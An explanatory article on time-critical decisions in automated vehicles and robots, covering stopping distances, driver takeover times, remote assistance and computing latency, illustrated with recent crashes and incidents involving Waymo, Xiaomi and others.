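# Time-critical decisions in self-driving vehicles and robots when no human can intervene

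## What makes a decision time-critical

A decision by a self-driving car or mobile robot is time-critical when even the right answer becomes useless within moments, because by then the car has hit something or the robot has fallen over. Only a few of their decisions are this urgent. In a self-driving car, the automated driving system (ADS) makes these decisions. An ADS is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while the system is on, without a human watching the road.

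Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h on a city street when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 25 m ahead. At 13.9 m per second, the car will reach her in 1.8 s if nothing changes. A passenger who was reading has little chance of looking up, making sense of the scene and braking in that time, so the car has to respond on its own.

A self-driving car responds to a pedestrian through a loop that repeats many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the street, and software picks out the pedestrian and estimates where she is heading. The software then decides on a response, in this case hard braking, and sends commands to the brakes and steering. The car slows, and the loop starts again from its new position. Some systems split this work among separate programs, while others use one neural network that turns camera images directly into steering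 and brake commands. In both designs, the command that reaches the brakes is based on slightly old information about the street. Latency is the length of that delay, from the moment an event reaches the sensors to the moment the brakes, steering or motors act on it.

### Time to collision and the time budget

The 1.8 s in the example is the time to collision, which is how long it will take two road users to meet if both continue as predicted. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) traces the measure to a 1972 paper by Hayward. In this example, the 1.8 s is also the time budget, which is the time available before a collision or before the system reaches its limit.

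The car can't use all of that time for sensing and deciding, because it also needs room to brake. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) reviews such measures, including several that give the time left to act. Time to brake is the time left until braking can no longer prevent the collision, and time to steer is the same for swerving. Time to react is the longest of these times across all the manoeuvres under consideration. In the example, the car needs about 12 m to stop from 50 km/h, so it has to start braking within the first 13 m, or 0.93 s, which is about half the time to collision.

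Time to collision has a worse problem with pedestrians. In its common form, it treats each road user as a point that will continue its present motion in a straight line. This works well when one car follows another. When paths cross, though, it counts a collision only if both points reach the same place at the same instant, which Westhofen and colleagues point out is rare. Otherwise the computed time is infinite, even for a very near miss. On simulated accident scenes, Gamerdinger and colleagues found that 99% of the pedestrians flagged by time to collision really were critical, but that it flagged only 3% of the critical ones. The test was severe because it counted a pedestrian as critical if she could reach the car's path by turning in any direction. But pedestrians do turn, and a car that brakes only when straight-line motion predicts a collision will brake late for those who turn into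 its path.

### How far a car travels before it stops

The distance a car needs has two parts. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff*, write it as

d = vL + v²/(2a)

where v is speed, L is latency and a is deceleration. During the delay the car keeps its speed and covers vL. It then takes v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, which gives v²/(2a).

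With a = 8 m/s², the results differ greatly across three delays: 0.1 s for a fast machine, 1.5 s for a driver watching the road, and 2.7 s for a person who was not driving and has to take over. The last delay is within the range found in experiments.

| Speed | Delay | Travelled during the delay | Travelled while braking | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 km/h | 0.1 s | 1.4 m | 12 m | 13 m |
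| 50 km/h | 1.5 s | 21 m | 12 m | 33 m |
| 50 km/h | 2.7 s | 38 m | 12 m | 50 m |
| 110 km/h | 0.1 s | 3 m | 58 m | 61 m |
| 110 km/h | 1.5 s | 46 m | 58 m | 104 m |
| 110 km/h | 2.7 s | 83 m | 58 m | 141 m |

Only the first of these cars stops before reaching the pedestrian 25 m away. The car with the 1.5 s delay has about 4 m left for braking and hits her at roughly 40 km/h, and the one with the 2.7 s delay hits her before its brakes come on. Impact speed rises quickly once the delay exceeds the 0.93 s deadline, reaching about 14 km/h for a delay of 1.0 s and about 28 km/h for 1.2 s.

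These figures depend on the assumed reaction times. The 1.5 s for a human driver comes from *Stopping distances*, a page by the British road safety charity Brake. Brake asked the research laboratory TRL to review research on drivers' reactions in emergencies, and TRL arrived at an average more than double the 0.67 s used in the official British stopping distances. An alert driver who reacts in 0.67 s would stop in about 21 m and avoid the pedestrian. The 0.1 s is optimistic for a machine. In *(hu)Man vs. Machine*, Amaritei, Blackadder and colleagues (2026) measured a delay of 0.277 s in the software of a student racing car, but even that would give a total stopping distance of only 16 m.

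The braking figure is slightly cautious for a dry road. *Decelerations for Vehicles with Anti-lock Brake Systems (ABS)* gives average decelerations of about 8.5 to 10.6 m/s² in tests of 20 late-model vehicles. Rain reduces deceleration rather abruptly. *Vehicle Deceleration Levels during Wet-to-Dry Transitions on an Asphalt Surface* reports a readily identifiable boundary between braking levels on dry and wet roads. If rain reduced a to 5 m/s², the car in the example would need 19 m for braking alone, and its deadline would shrink from 0.93 s to about 0.4 s.

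The same arithmetic applies to a real collision at lower speed. On 23 January 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a tall SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, and a driverless Waymo taxi struck the child. *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported minor injuries and a federal investigation. According to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. Braking at 8 m/s², that takes about 0.6 s and 3 m, and stopping completely would have taken less than half a metre more. Waymo also stated, based on its own model, that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

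Latency does more than lengthen the stopping distance. Each command is based on the car's earlier position and, in a bend, its earlier heading, so errors carry over into the next round of the control loop. Weng and Yun tested a driving network in a simulator with added delay. With delays of up to 100 ms, it completed 92 to 100% of its routes. At 200 ms, it completed at most 8% and collided in at least 83% of runs. An extra 100 ms adds only 1.4 m to a stop from 50 km/h, which is too little to explain the drop. The test had only 12 runs per configuration, and the interval between commands grew with the delay, so latency may not be the only cause. The threshold is also specific to that network.

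### Decisions that leave time for a person

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary published by the engineering body SAE International, follows a 1985 work by J. A. Michon in dividing driving into operational, tactical and strategic effort. These categories match three time scales fairly well.

Operational decisions take from milliseconds to about a second. They include braking for a pedestrian, making small steering corrections and keeping a legged robot balanced. Nobody outside the machine can contribute to them in that time.

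Tactical decisions, such as whether to change lanes or overtake, take seconds. A person can make them if they are already paying attention or if the car can safely wait for an answer, which it can often do by slowing down or staying in its lane.

Strategic decisions concern whether to travel, when, and by which route, and there are minutes or more to make them. For example, an operator who sees a storm coming has time to keep a whole fleet parked.

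People influence the fastest decisions in advance. Engineers choose how hard the car may brake and how sure the software must be that a shape is a pedestrian before the car brakes. They also limit its speed. According to the stopping formula, a car with a 0.1 s delay can travel at up to 69 km/h and still stop within 25 m on a dry road. With a delay of 1.5 s the limit is 41 km/h, and with 2.7 s it is 28 km/h. Rule 126 in The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, the official British guidance, likewise tells human drivers to keep to a speed at which they can stop within the distance they can see to be clear.

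### Supervising, taking over and giving advice

SAE International defines six levels of driving automation, according to whether a person or the system performs each part of the driving task.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | When the system can't continue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver and system share them | Driver | Driver |
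| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | A person takes over when asked |
| 4 | System | System | System |
| 5 | System | System | System |

Systems at levels 1 to 4 are designed to work only in certain conditions, such as particular roads, speeds and weather. The standard calls these conditions the operational design domain. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Level 5 has no such limits and covers any road that a typical driver could manage. Strictly, the term ADS applies only from level 3 up.

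The manufacturer assigns an automation level to describe how the human and the system divide the driving roles, not how well the system drives. Even at a low level, the system may make some of the fast decisions. A car whose only automation is emergency braking is at level 0, because the braking is a momentary intervention, but in an emergency the system may well brake before the driver does.

At levels 1 and 2, the driver must constantly watch the road and the system and correct mistakes without waiting for an alert. If a level 2 car fails to brake for the pedestrian, the driver is supposed to brake within the same 1.8 s.

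At level 3, the person may look away but must be able to take over. SAE International compares this readiness to being able to hear a fire alarm without having monitored it. After asking for help, a level 3 system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds. This works when the system can anticipate its limit, as when a traffic jam is ending or a radar is failing. It doesn't work for a sudden hazard such as a pedestrian in the road, and SAE doesn't rely on it there, since it explicitly includes safety- and time-critical responses in the normal operation of an automated driving system (ADS). Vehicle faults are more awkward because SAE also expects the level 3 user to respond to obvious failures such as a burst tyre, which happens without warning.

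At level 4, nobody in the vehicle has to respond when the system can't continue, because the system itself brings the car to a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as a stable, stopped state. Operators may still provide remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives the vehicle information or suggests a path while the vehicle controls its own motion. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops because it detects an object that looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The car has already dealt with the hazard by stopping, so the assistant can take as long as needed to answer. In remote driving, however, a distant person steers and brakes in real time, so the formula must include the delays of both the person and the communication link.

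### Machines that can't simply stop

Braking is usually a good response for a car, even when the software cannot reliably identify what it has detected. A stationary car is fairly safe in a side street but much less safe in the fast lane of a motorway.

An industrial arm may have less time to react than a car, because the person working beside it can be centimetres away. But the arm stands on a fixed base, and stopping it normally removes the danger unless it has already trapped someone.

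A walking robot can't safely cut power to its motors in mid-step, because it would fall, possibly onto a person. It also always has limited time to correct its balance. In a simple model of a body whose centre of mass is 1 m above the ground, an uncorrected lean nearly triples about every third of a second.

An aircraft may have minutes to deal with a fault at cruising height but only seconds close to the ground. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so the safe response has to include flying on to somewhere it can land.

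## What drivers and remote operators can do in the time available

When a level 3 car reaches its limit, it issues a takeover request to the driver, who may be reading or watching a film. Takeover time is measured from this request, or from the critical event if there is no request, to the driver's first deliberate control input. It averages 2.7 s in experiments. A remote operator also has to wait for the network and may have to handle requests from dozens of other cars.

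### From the alert to the first input

When the alert comes, the driver notices the sound or vibration, looks up at the road, works out what is wrong, such as a stopped lorry or lane markings that have run out, and chooses between braking and steering. Meanwhile, they put down whatever they were holding and move their hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. Takeover time ends at the driver's first real input, which many experimenters define as at least 2° of steering or 10% of brake pedal travel.

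Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) report in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* that moving the arms can take longer than noticing the alert and thinking about it. Research reviewed by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* found that drivers take about the same time to get their hands and feet ready in different traffic scenes. A driver can therefore grip the wheel before understanding the scene, and we can't tell from the time of their first input whether they understood it.

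### Why takeover times differ so much

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants in total and supplied 520 mean takeover times. These means averaged 2.72 s and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s. The slowest drivers had a 60 s countdown and no reason to hurry. People who only had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared were among the fastest, averaging 0.87 s with a standard deviation of 0.24 s.

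Even 0.87 s is only 0.06 s less than the 0.93 s deadline for the pedestrian 25 m ahead. If the response times in the stop-sign experiment followed a bell curve, about 40% of them would have exceeded it.

Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to separate the causes by changing one condition at a time. In the baseline case, a level 3 driver is looking at something they aren't holding when an audible alert sounds. The situation is urgent, and no other traffic affects the response. The distances below are calculated from the model's times.

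| Condition | Mean takeover time | Distance at 110 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 2.15 s | 66 m |
| Level 2 instead of level 3 | 1.62 s | 50 m |
| No visual task | 1.95 s | 60 m |
| Other traffic nearby | 2.58 s | 79 m |
| Alert without sound | 2.66 s | 81 m |
| Device in the hand | 2.71 s | 83 m |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s | 105 m |

The model uses the logarithm of takeover time, so the effects multiply. A driver holding a phone in traffic needs about 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 = 3.25 s, and at 110 km/h the car travels 99 m before they touch the controls.

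Urgency has the largest effect in the table. When drivers have more time, they use it, for example to check the mirrors or sit up properly. Takeover time therefore reflects how quickly people want to respond as well as how quickly they can. This may explain why Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, even though some of the experiments compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. For the same reason, they argue that a low mean takeover time shouldn't necessarily be a design target.

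The type of alert matters mainly when it is purely visual, since a driver looking at a phone can miss a light on the dashboard. Only a handful of studies compared alert types directly, and in those, drivers responded about 1.4 s sooner to a sound or a vibration than to a visual alert alone. Alerts that also indicated the direction of the hazard didn't shorten the mean takeover time. They might still help drivers choose the right response, which takeover time doesn't measure.

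The absolute times are less reliable than the comparisons. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and people who know that nothing can hit them may respond more slowly. Other features of the experiments make the averages too short. Most studies tested the same people repeatedly, and drivers were a second faster at their second takeover than at their first, whereas an owner might go months between requests. The published means also exclude participants who never responded.

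Times recorded in real cars have been shorter than those in simulators. Liang and colleagues analysed 1,143 cases reported by four manufacturers and found an average of 1.14 s, with averages for individual manufacturers ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 s. Because of this gap, they caution against applying simulator results to real roads. But the gap may be due as much to who was driving. Manufacturers' records of this kind come largely from trained test drivers who are already watching the road, so they are poor evidence of how quickly an owner who has been watching a film would respond.

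### How much warning a driver needs

A driver who has just touched the wheel still has to avoid the hazard. Liang and colleagues call the time left to do this the takeover buffer, which is the time budget minus the takeover time. If a driver has 7 s and takes 3 s to respond, the buffer is 4 s. A negative buffer means the car reaches its limit before the driver responds.

In one experiment, drivers at 60 km/h took a mean of 2.07 s to respond when they had 3 s, and 2.98 s when they had 7 s. With 7 s, they responded more slowly but had an average of about 4 s left, up from about 0.9 s.

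Designers can't safely set the budget from mean takeover times because the distribution is right-skewed, with most drivers responding within a few seconds but a few taking much longer. In another experiment on the list, young drivers who were reading had a mean takeover time of 3.61 s and a standard deviation of 1.79 s. If their times followed a log-normal curve, a common right-skewed shape, half of the drivers would respond within 3.2 s, but 5% would need more than 7 s and 1% more than 9.6 s. A budget equal to the mean would leave about 41% of them with no buffer.

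Researchers have most commonly given distracted drivers seven seconds to take over, so a 5% failure rate at seven seconds would be serious. The real rate might be lower, because these drivers were in no hurry and would probably have responded faster in an emergency. But a curve fitted to people who are awake doesn't apply to a driver who has fallen asleep.

Liang and colleagues list experiments whose recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 s. The recommendations differ partly because the experiments used different speeds and traffic, and partly because the teams defined a good takeover differently. A longer budget isn't always better, because a driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may dismiss an early request as a false alarm.

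Under UN Regulation 157, the international rule for level 3 lane-keeping systems on motorways, a car must begin to bring itself to a stop if the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, but normally no earlier than 10 s after the request started. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car that doesn't slow down covers 361 m in that time. On the log-normal curve for the drivers who were reading, about 0.8% would still not have responded after 10 s.

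Those drivers don't necessarily crash, because the system keeps control until someone takes over or the car has stopped. This makes the regulation much safer than a 10 s countdown alone. The regulation also requires the system to brake or swerve on its own when a collision is imminent, so the 10 s applies only to problems that the car can detect in advance or that won't cause a crash while it waits.

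### A quick response can still fail

Takeover time measures how soon a driver acts, but a fast response may be a poor one. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. A very short takeover time can therefore be a sign that the request to take over came too late.

A fatal crash in China fits this pattern. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7, an electric car, hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, and three people died. The car was using a level 2 system, so the driver was supposed to be watching the road. Roadworks had closed the lane ahead. Xiaomi published this timeline a few days later:

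| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 22:36:48 | The car warns that the driver's hands are off the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | At 116 km/h, the system warns of an obstacle and starts to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steers left and presses the brake pedal about a third of the way |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier, at about 97 km/h by Xiaomi's estimate |

The driver responded in about a second, roughly half the 2.14 s that Zhang and colleagues found on average for level 2 systems. But at 116 km/h, the car would have travelled 32 m in that second and needed another 65 m to stop under hard braking, 97 m in total. It covered roughly 60 to 120 m between the warning and the impact. Even full braking might not have stopped it in time, and the driver also had to decide whether to steer around the barrier in the dark. The warning left almost no margin, though Xiaomi's timestamps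 are too coarse to determine whether a better response would have prevented the crash.

### Keeping a driver who watches the road

Despite the Xiaomi crash, there is a good case for keeping a supervising driver. A driver who is supervising properly already understands the traffic, which removes the slowest part of many takeovers. More importantly, they can catch mistakes that the system doesn't detect. A car that has wrongly classified a barrier as open road won't issue a takeover request to a level 3 driver who is reading a book, but a level 2 driver watching the road can see the barrier.

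People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour. Writing about automation in general in 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they can and leave people to monitor the result, which people do poorly, and that the skills people would need in an emergency fade from lack of practice.

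Drivers pay less attention as the system improves. Someone whose car makes a mistake every few months, rather than every ten minutes, learns from experience that watching is pointless. Paying and training drivers doesn't fully solve the problem. In 2018, a professional safety driver was looking at a phone shortly before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Cameras that track the driver's eyes can help, but a person can look at the road without paying attention to it.

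Supervision is most useful early in a system's development, when trained drivers work short shifts and have frequent errors to correct. It is a weak safeguard when an ordinary owner supervises a car that almost never fails, and especially weak against a hazard that leaves one second to react.

### Advice from a distant office

Driverless taxis and trucks have nobody on board to take over, but remote operators can help them over a mobile network. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how they use these operators.

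The companies mostly describe remote assistance, in which the car sends a person camera views and a question, sometimes with a plan to approve. The person sends back an answer, an approval or a suggested path, and the car's software decides whether and how to act on it. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example of when a truck might send such a question. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the motorway.

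Motional's letter describes a car that finds its lane blocked in a pick-up area. The car stops and proposes a plan, and the remote assistant might suggest two lane changes instead of waiting. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles. That share has since fallen to about 6%, which Motional attributes to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. These percentages don't measure whether its cars ask for help less often overall.

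*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) lists the delays that the companies disclosed. Each delay is for sending information in one direction. A dash means that the report gives no figure.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | – |
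| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to person, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

The office considers the variation a safety problem because a slow connection could leave a car in danger while it waits for guidance. But the network accounts for only a small part of the delay in remote assistance. According to Waymo's letter, the whole exchange takes a matter of seconds on average, including the time the assistant takes to look at the scene and answer. Cutting 100 ms from the transmission would barely shorten the exchange.

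Waymo also says in its letter that these requests aren't meant for avoiding collisions, and that its cars resolve the vast majority of them before a person answers. Remote staff can do nothing about a child who runs into the road. After the January 2026 collision in Santa Monica, a remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to move to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

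A more relevant danger is that the answer may be out of date. A car at 50 km/h covers 42 m in 3 s, and a cyclist can enter a path that was clear when the assistant looked at it, so the car has to check the suggestion against its sensor data just before it moves. According to Motional's letter, its cars typically request help while stationary or moving very slowly, which reduces the problem further. Waymo's cars may keep driving while they wait for an answer.

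### Driving over the network

Remote driving makes braking depend on a person's reaction time again, and it adds the network delay twice, once for the video and once for the command. With Waymo's US delay of 150 ms each way and a reaction time of 1.5 s, the total is 1.8 s. A car travelling at 50 km/h would reach the pedestrian 25 m ahead just as its brakes came on. Even if the remote driver reacted in 0.67 s, the total of 0.97 s would exceed the 0.93 s deadline, and the car would hit the pedestrian at about 10 km/h. The same network delay would affect a car that ran its driving software in a distant data centre.

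Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard setting a comparable limit for remote assistance. A single limit for remote driving would be too simple, since the same delay matters far less at walking pace.

The companies that allow any remote movement rely on low speed. Tesla's letter describes direct control as a last resort for moving a car out of a compromising position. Staff can take over only when the car is at or below 2 mph, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). If Tesla's total delay were 1.8 s, a car at 10 mph would travel about 8 m before braking and stop after a little more than 9 m. That distance is manageable on a quiet street with a clear view, but too long if a child steps out 5 m ahead.

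Waymo says it doesn't use remote drivers. Its staff have a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get it out of a traffic lane and onto the shoulder of a fast road. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

A remote driver can handle only one moving car at a time, but an assistant who spends seconds on each request can serve many. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, although not all of them are on the road at once.

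Human Progress, a project of the Cato Institute, contrasts this with China, where it says regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles before loosening the rule. It concludes that Waymo's cars handle the vast majority of situations without requesting human help.

The 70 assistants on duty clearly aren't driving Waymo's cars, but they could be helping on every trip. Waymo reports more than 400,000 rides a week, which is about 2,400 an hour, or 34 for each assistant. If every ride led to one request, an assistant would have about 106 s to deal with it. The number of requests per mile would show how often assistants help, but Markey's office reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. In its letter, Waymo calls such data a trade secret and says that requests per mile have fallen over time.

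The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) released its findings on 31 March and said the senator was preparing legislation on network delays, staff qualifications and reporting. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to investigate.

### A wrong answer in Austin

A remote assistant can have plenty of time and still give bad advice. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. The road was undivided, with two through lanes in each direction and a turning lane. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended. Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

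The preliminary report in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the sequence. An empty Waymo car approached the bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth vehicle passed in the lane to the car's right.

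An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

Markey's office asks whether the assistant held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The assistant was in Michigan, so the lack of a US licence seems an unlikely explanation. An ordinary network delay doesn't explain the answer either, because the stop arms were still out when the car moved off. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause. The assistant may have misread the picture, had a poor view of the bus, or answered too quickly.

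The event also exposes a gap in the companies' main safeguard. All of them told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can do that when its sensors detect a cyclist in the suggested path. In Austin, though, the path was probably clear, and whether the car was allowed to take it depended on the question it had sent to the assistant. The software had not resolved that question itself, so it had no basis for overruling the assistant's "No".

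A better rule would have given more weight to the risk of passing a bus that is still loading, which can kill a child, than to the minute lost by waiting behind one that has finished. When a car detects what may be active signals, it could stay stopped until its own sensors show that the arms have folded, or until a second person confirms that it can move. Waymo had already recalled its software over school-bus violations in December 2025, and *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reported a new federal inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

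### When every car asks at once

One assistant can serve dozens of cars only if those cars need help at different times. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused cars to need help at the same time. At its peak, the power cut affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark at major junctions, and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

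Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, but it sometimes asks a person to confirm that choice first. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day, but that many of the confirmation requests came at once. Staff fell behind, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

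Suppose each answer takes 30 s, so 70 assistants can handle 140 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars send requests in the same minute, the last one waits about seven minutes. It may then reach another traffic light that is out at the next junction and have to send another request. Meanwhile, traffic has built up behind it, which makes the next scene harder to judge.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. A car that loses its connection can't get remote help, and the companies state that theirs will then come to a safe stop. That may be enough for a single car on a quiet street, but a stopped car can block others, and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Clearing them may require moving particular cars in a particular order, which is difficult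 if each remote assistant sees only one car's request.

Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reported that the company was also updating the software to give cars more information about regional power cuts. That should reduce unnecessary requests to remote operators, since a car with data showing that the whole district has lost power has less need to send a request at each light.

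An earthquake would be a harder test because it could damage roads as well as cut power and communications. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

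## Where the time goes between sensor and brake

A car travelling at 50 km/h has 0.93 s to start braking for a pedestrian 25 m ahead, and its cameras, computers and brakes use up part of that time. The neural network may account for only a small share of this delay, so its speed is a poor measure of the total.

### One image's route through the car

If the pedestrian steps off the kerb just after a camera running at 30 frames per second has taken a picture, up to 33 ms pass before it takes the next one. The camera collects light, reads the image off its sensor and sends it to the computer. There, a detection network finds the pedestrian in the image, and a tracking program links her to earlier detections and estimates her speed. A prediction program works out where she is likely to go, and a planner chooses how hard to brake and where to steer. The command then crosses the car's internal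 network to the controllers that physically move the brakes and steering.

The times below come from four different systems. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) covers a remotely driven test car. In *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears*, Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava (2026) timed a family of detection networks on a low-power computer that fits in a vehicle. In *COLA*, Liu, Wang and Zhao (2023) timed Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's driving software, on a desktop computer with two graphics cards. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) installed public driving networks in a full-size laboratory vehicle.

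| Stage | Time | System |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event in the street to image in the computer | about 120 ms | Remotely driven car |
| Detection alone | 79 to 126 ms | Low-power computer |
| Detection, tracking, prediction and planning | 74 ms on average, 203 ms at worst | Apollo on a desktop computer |
| Wait for the next control step | up to 10 ms | Laboratory vehicle |
| Steering command to wheel movement | about 270 ms (estimated) | Remotely driven car |

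The delay depends heavily on the hardware, as detection alone takes longer on the low-power computer than Apollo's whole chain takes on the desktop. The camera delay, Apollo's average, the control step and the steering delay add up to about 0.47 s. This sum is rough because it combines figures from different systems and uses steering in place of brakes, which need time to build up pressure. A car with that delay would still stop before reaching the pedestrian on a dry road, but on the wet road where the deadline was about 0.4 s, it would hit her at about 11 km/h.

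Tracking can add a delay that none of these figures include. The software ignores a new object until it has appeared in several frames, to avoid braking for objects that don't exist. If it requires three detections at ten frames per second, the planner receives data about the pedestrian 0.2 s after the first detection, even though the software processes every frame on time.

A faster network may therefore help very little. In the model car described in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026), the network took 2.5 ms of the median 59.5 ms between the camera and the motor command. Large networks take a bigger share of the delay, but the other steps still add to it. DriveVA, one of the networks in the laboratory vehicle, computed a plan in 1.03 s, but the plan arrived a median of 1.50 s after the camera delivered its newest image. Converting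 images and passing data between programs took up most of the difference. Huang and colleagues timed six networks on board and found that five met a 1.2 s deadline on computing time alone, but only three met it when the whole delay was counted.

### Why the slowest cycles matter most

Liu and colleagues simulated four emergencies and delayed the car's commands a little more each time until it crashed. A car following 10 m behind another at 35 km/h could avoid a crash with a delay of up to 411 ms when the car ahead braked. At 25 km/h, the limit was 236 ms when another vehicle cut in 4.7 m ahead, and 160 ms when a hazard emerged from behind an obstruction 3.9 m away. Apollo's average delay of 74 ms was short enough for all four emergencies, but its worst case of 203 ms was too long for the hidden hazard.

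Slow cycles also tend to come at bad moments, because every extra car and pedestrian gives the prediction and planning programs more to calculate. In heavy traffic, prediction latency rose by a factor of about 1.5 and planning latency by about 1.8. A median taken over hours of driving may not show this increase, since it mostly reflects latency on empty roads.

Jitter is the variation in delay from one cycle to the next. It accumulates along a chain of programs. If each of five programs independently runs slowly in 1% of cycles, about 5% of cycles include at least one slow program.

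In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) set their driving software's response time at 0.319 s, the 99th percentile in simulation. At ten cycles a second, the software takes longer than that about once every ten seconds. They consider this acceptable because the next cycle starts 0.1 s later and will probably be on time. That is reasonable if slow cycles occur at random, but much less so if a crowded junction slows every cycle for several seconds.

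Sharing a processor makes jitter worse. In an extreme example from another field with hard deadlines, a control network missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines when four other busy programs ran on the same processor core (*Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?*, 2026). Giving the network real-time priority, so that it always ran first, solved the problem.

A program with priority on one core can still be delayed. The main processor normally has to start each job on the graphics processor, and *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) reports that other programs could delay this step even when the launching program had a core to itself. Letting the graphics processor run the loop on its own reduced jitter by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 for three image networks. In Apollo, tasks also queue to move data to the graphics processor, and one transfer took 0.47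 ms on average and 19 ms at worst.

### The worst case is hard to establish

Engineers traditionally try to find the worst-case execution time of safety-critical software, the longest a program can take on given hardware with any permitted input. For a simple brake controller, they can trace every path through the program and add up the times of the steps on the slowest one.

The difficulty in applying this method comes mostly from the hardware and the programs around the image network. Programs that sort the network's detections, for example, take longer when there are more objects. An ordinary image network itself seems well suited to the method because it performs the same operations on every image, and Liu and colleagues found that Apollo's networks had fairly stable running times.

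A graphics processor runs thousands of small calculations at once, and outsiders can't see exactly how it schedules them. *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (2026) calls the hardware a black box, which forces analysts to make pessimistic assumptions. Networks sharing the processor also slow one another down, by amounts that depend on which calculations coincide. If analysts assume the worst overlap at every step, their time estimate is so long that the car would need far more computing power than it normally uses.

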